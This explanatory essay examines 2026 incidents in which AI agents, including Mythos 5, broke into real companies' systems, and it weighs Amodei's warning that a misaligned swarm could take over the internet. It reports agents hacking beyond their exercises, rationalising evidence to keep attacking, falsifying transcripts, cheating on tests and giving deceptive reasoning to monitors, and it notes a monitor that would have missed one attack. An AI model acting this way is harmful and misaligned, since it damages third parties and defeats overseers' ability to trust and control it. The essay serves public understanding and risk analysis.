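| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually recognised that they were real and stopped |

Anthropic now finds two faults in the models. One is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

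The evidence for biased reasoning comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 case. When researchers reran parts of the attack with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same signs without the history of the attack were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could read the evidence correctly, at least when it had no task to finish.

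Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between agents in the four incidents, each of which involved a single agent working on its assigned exercise. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The finding about concealment is Anthropic's own, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. The finding also doesn't cover another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the model had internet access by design.

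The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Serious incidents therefore seem rare, but a model seldom gets both an instruction to attack and an open connection. When Anthropic recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time.

### From one or two years to six to twelve months

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine the equivalent of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that AI this powerful "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be considerably further off. Fortune (2026) judged at the time that he had been largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities, but less so about their effects. In early 2025, for example, he had predicted that AI would write up to 90% of code within six to nine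 months, which proved largely true at Anthropic itself.

By June, Claude Mythos Preview had convinced Amodei that AI posed a real danger to computer security. He wrote that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after.

His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave a much shorter timeline for the last of these (Amodei, 2026). Amodei considered a later swarm about as misaligned as the one in the July attack but more capable. Because AI was improving at an accelerating rate, he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

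Six to twelve months from that date is 12 March to 12 September 2027. The warning is a capability claim, like the one Amodei made to the Senate in 2023, and it depends on the swarm being misaligned. Headlines such as NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* left out that condition.

If nothing has happened by September 2027, that will not refute him, because the capability might exist in well-behaved models or companies might have slowed down as he asked. A fairer test would be to release agents without safeguards into a large, varied and defended imitation of the internet, and see whether they could spread through it and keep control while people tried to remove them. If companies had not slowed down and the best agents still failed this test badly, he would have been wrong about the timing.

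Like Amodei, Ajeya Cotra gave a timescale of months. Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, wrote in August that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier. The 50% is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. She expected extremely rapid progress over the next six months and was not sure that there would be another warning.

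### What the deadline depends on

The warning depends first on the pace of improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, but gave no figures. One public sign of fast progress is that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

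The deadline depends on the acceleration being real, because progress at the old rate, though fast, might not be enough. Anthropic's tests in 2025 suggested that models' hacking abilities were doubling every six months. At that rate, they would be two to four times as great after six to twelve months. In July, about 700 agents got into dozens of servers at one company. We can't easily convert an ability score into a number of computers, but a fourfold improvement seems far from enough to reach the entire internet.

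Amodei attributes the acceleration mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. In January he thought AI might be one or two years from doing this by itself, and by September he said the process was starting across the industry. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) provide the best evidence against rapid self-improvement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks.

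That result is evidence against AI replacing researchers soon, but weaker evidence against AI speeding them up, because much of a researcher's work is programming that a computer can check. Hacking is also easy to check, because an exploit either works or fails. Agents could therefore become much better at breaking into computers even if they remained poor at original research.

The third premise is that models will still be misaligned in 2027. In May, before the July attack, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Models have improved somewhat since. In Anthropic's recreated incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models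 did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, though more alignment training seemed to reduce it.

A low average rate of misbehaviour may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised project. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one would start such a project is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. In July, a single agent set up the main channel of communication, and more than 50 others joined it within hours. The chance of a swarm therefore depends heavily on whether other agents go along with the project.

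Defences also have to lag behind. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The first two organisations Anthropic contacted after its incidents had not noticed the intrusions. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

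Anthropic's other defences did better. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, and the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI has since tightened isolation and spent more on monitoring. These measures should make a repeat of July less likely, but they have been tried mainly against behaviour the companies already knew about, so it is less clear how well they would work against something new.

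### Whether anything could take over the whole internet

Amodei also assumes that a sufficiently skilled swarm could take over the internet, which many security experts doubt. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News (*Could AI really take over the internet?*) that the internet is a network of networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems. It has no central switch, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part.

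John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, added that a takeover would require an enormous amount of computing power, and advanced chips are scarce. The July agents did not have this problem because they ran on OpenAI's computers. Criminals have also run AI models at their victims' expense. But OpenAI could turn off its own computers. To be "persistent", as Amodei put it, a swarm would have to keep running elsewhere, or leave behind simpler software that could work without it, even as defenders adapted.

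These objections make control of the entire internet unlikely by September 2027, but they count less against damage on the scale Amodei described. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage without taking over the internet, and $200 billion would be 20 times that. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". He worries more about an out-of-control AI causing an industrial accident, though the AI would have to get past the obstacles that protect physical equipment.

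### Agreement and resignations

Amodei's main competitors agreed with him within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to Financial Express's *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own warning from 2023. Altman's and Musk's support for slowing down shows that the concern extends beyond Anthropic, but neither endorsed the estimate of six to twelve months.

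Some of Anthropic's own staff thought the company was adding to the danger. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The day before the essay, Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and said he wanted to hold AI companies accountable. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) quotes Benton's explanation that safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop.

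On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release their companies' strongest models. Daily Sabah summarises two reasons. Training models by rewarding them for passing tests can teach them to cheat, as it did in the Hugging Face case. The most advanced internal models also reportedly give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some of the employees thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

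These people have seen models that outsiders cannot test, so their fears are worth taking seriously. But two dozen people are a small sample of two large companies, and probably an unusual one, because employees who are not worried have little reason to call a journalist. The published accounts also do not include the test results behind these fears.

The warnings also affected how people explained unrelated failures. After the November outages at Microsoft and in American air traffic, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said a technology contact believed "SI" could be responsible. (President Trump had announced in September that the government would call AI "super intelligence".) Mullin also said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, such as installing a router.

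### The dispute over motives

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who studies real attacks at the security company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks the industry's doomsday scenarios "don't really hold water". In the Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk*, he called them "sci-fi" that appeals to a childish style of thinking and helps AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. In the same article, Coxon admits that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. This gives some support to Guerrero-Saade's complaint, because a threat is hard to test and easy to exaggerate when nobody can describe it step by step.

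Amodei openly says that Anthropic's reputation for responsibility helps it hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He sees this as a way to make competitors behave better. His openness only partly answers the charge of bad faith, because a sincere belief can still persist because it is useful. But the same fears led Coxon and Benton to leave.

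The journalist Brian Merchant makes a commercial version of the charge. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he argues that the story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". A warning that a product could take over the internet also advertises the product's power. If the public accepts that AI is that dangerous, it may also accept that only a few rich companies should build it.

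Part of Amodei's plan fits this suspicion. He wants the American government to let AI companies coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, which could require exemptions from competition law. In his September essay, he said coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies from competition with one another, and perhaps from newcomers.

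The main reply is that the companies are now losing time and money because of the danger. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the break-in, and it says its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price on the day of the Axios report. A single day's fall could have had other causes.

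Delays that a company accepts alone are better evidence of sincerity than support for a slowdown that would also bind its competitors. But OpenAI's delays followed a break-in by its own agents, and it would have had to repair its systems whatever it believed about 2027. Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and that executives toned down their private fears when they spoke in public. He had just accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so he had little reason to help them sell AI.

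None of this shows whether the warning is correct. The perpetrators' own messages document the July attack. Outside researchers have examined those messages, which are equally good evidence whatever the executives' motives. The deadline has no such evidence and depends on Amodei's judgement, so his motives are more relevant there.

### Fast progress and slow institutions

Kapoor and colleagues call AI a transformative technology, expect it to go on improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They do not accuse anyone of exaggerating its abilities, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the models improve. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found better ways to run them. They criticise AI executives and some of the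 industry's fiercest opponents for ignoring such obstacles.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that a new ability will quickly change society, but it applies less well to attacks. A hospital has to retrain staff and change its procedures before it can benefit from AI, but attackers can use AI against it before it does either. Slow organisations also install security updates late and forget about old systems, so human slowness could make Amodei's scenario worse.

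Attackers still face the obstacles that protect networks and physical equipment. Kapoor and colleagues' general point also applies to the damage, which depends on both how many computers a swarm controls and how quickly people can restore services.

### Slowing down or building resilience

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, reports that in January Amodei considered it basically impossible to slow AI down, because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back. By September he wanted to try to slow it down. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that matter now, but that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models. He thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

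His September plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators continuous access, companies in democracies would coordinate their pace, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, offering the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and has since begun working with them. Such access would address one of the older complaints about Anthropic, that nobody outside the company could check its evidence.

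In November he proposed five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That puts him between the critics who see no emergency and the employees who want training to end. Some politicians want to act sooner than he does, including Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until 2027.

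Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time but object to making it the main protection. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. Against cyberattacks, resilience would include quicker updates, separate networks, working backups and staff who can run a plant without computers.

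The two programmes are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about which deserves priority. If Amodei's dates are right, resilience has a serious weakness, because even Kapoor and colleagues think organisations change slowly. Millions of businesses and public bodies will not rebuild their defences by September 2027, but a few AI companies could tighten their tests within weeks. If the dates are wrong, better updates and backups would still protect people from criminals and spies who already use AI, but an unnecessary slowdown would delay the medical advances Amodei hopes for.

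Slowing down also works only if enough developers take part. If the leading companies halved their pace for two years, they would end up a year behind where they would otherwise have been. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so open developers who kept up their old pace would catch up with the leaders or overtake them. Open developers might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and its safeguards will then not cover every agent that could carry out such an attack.
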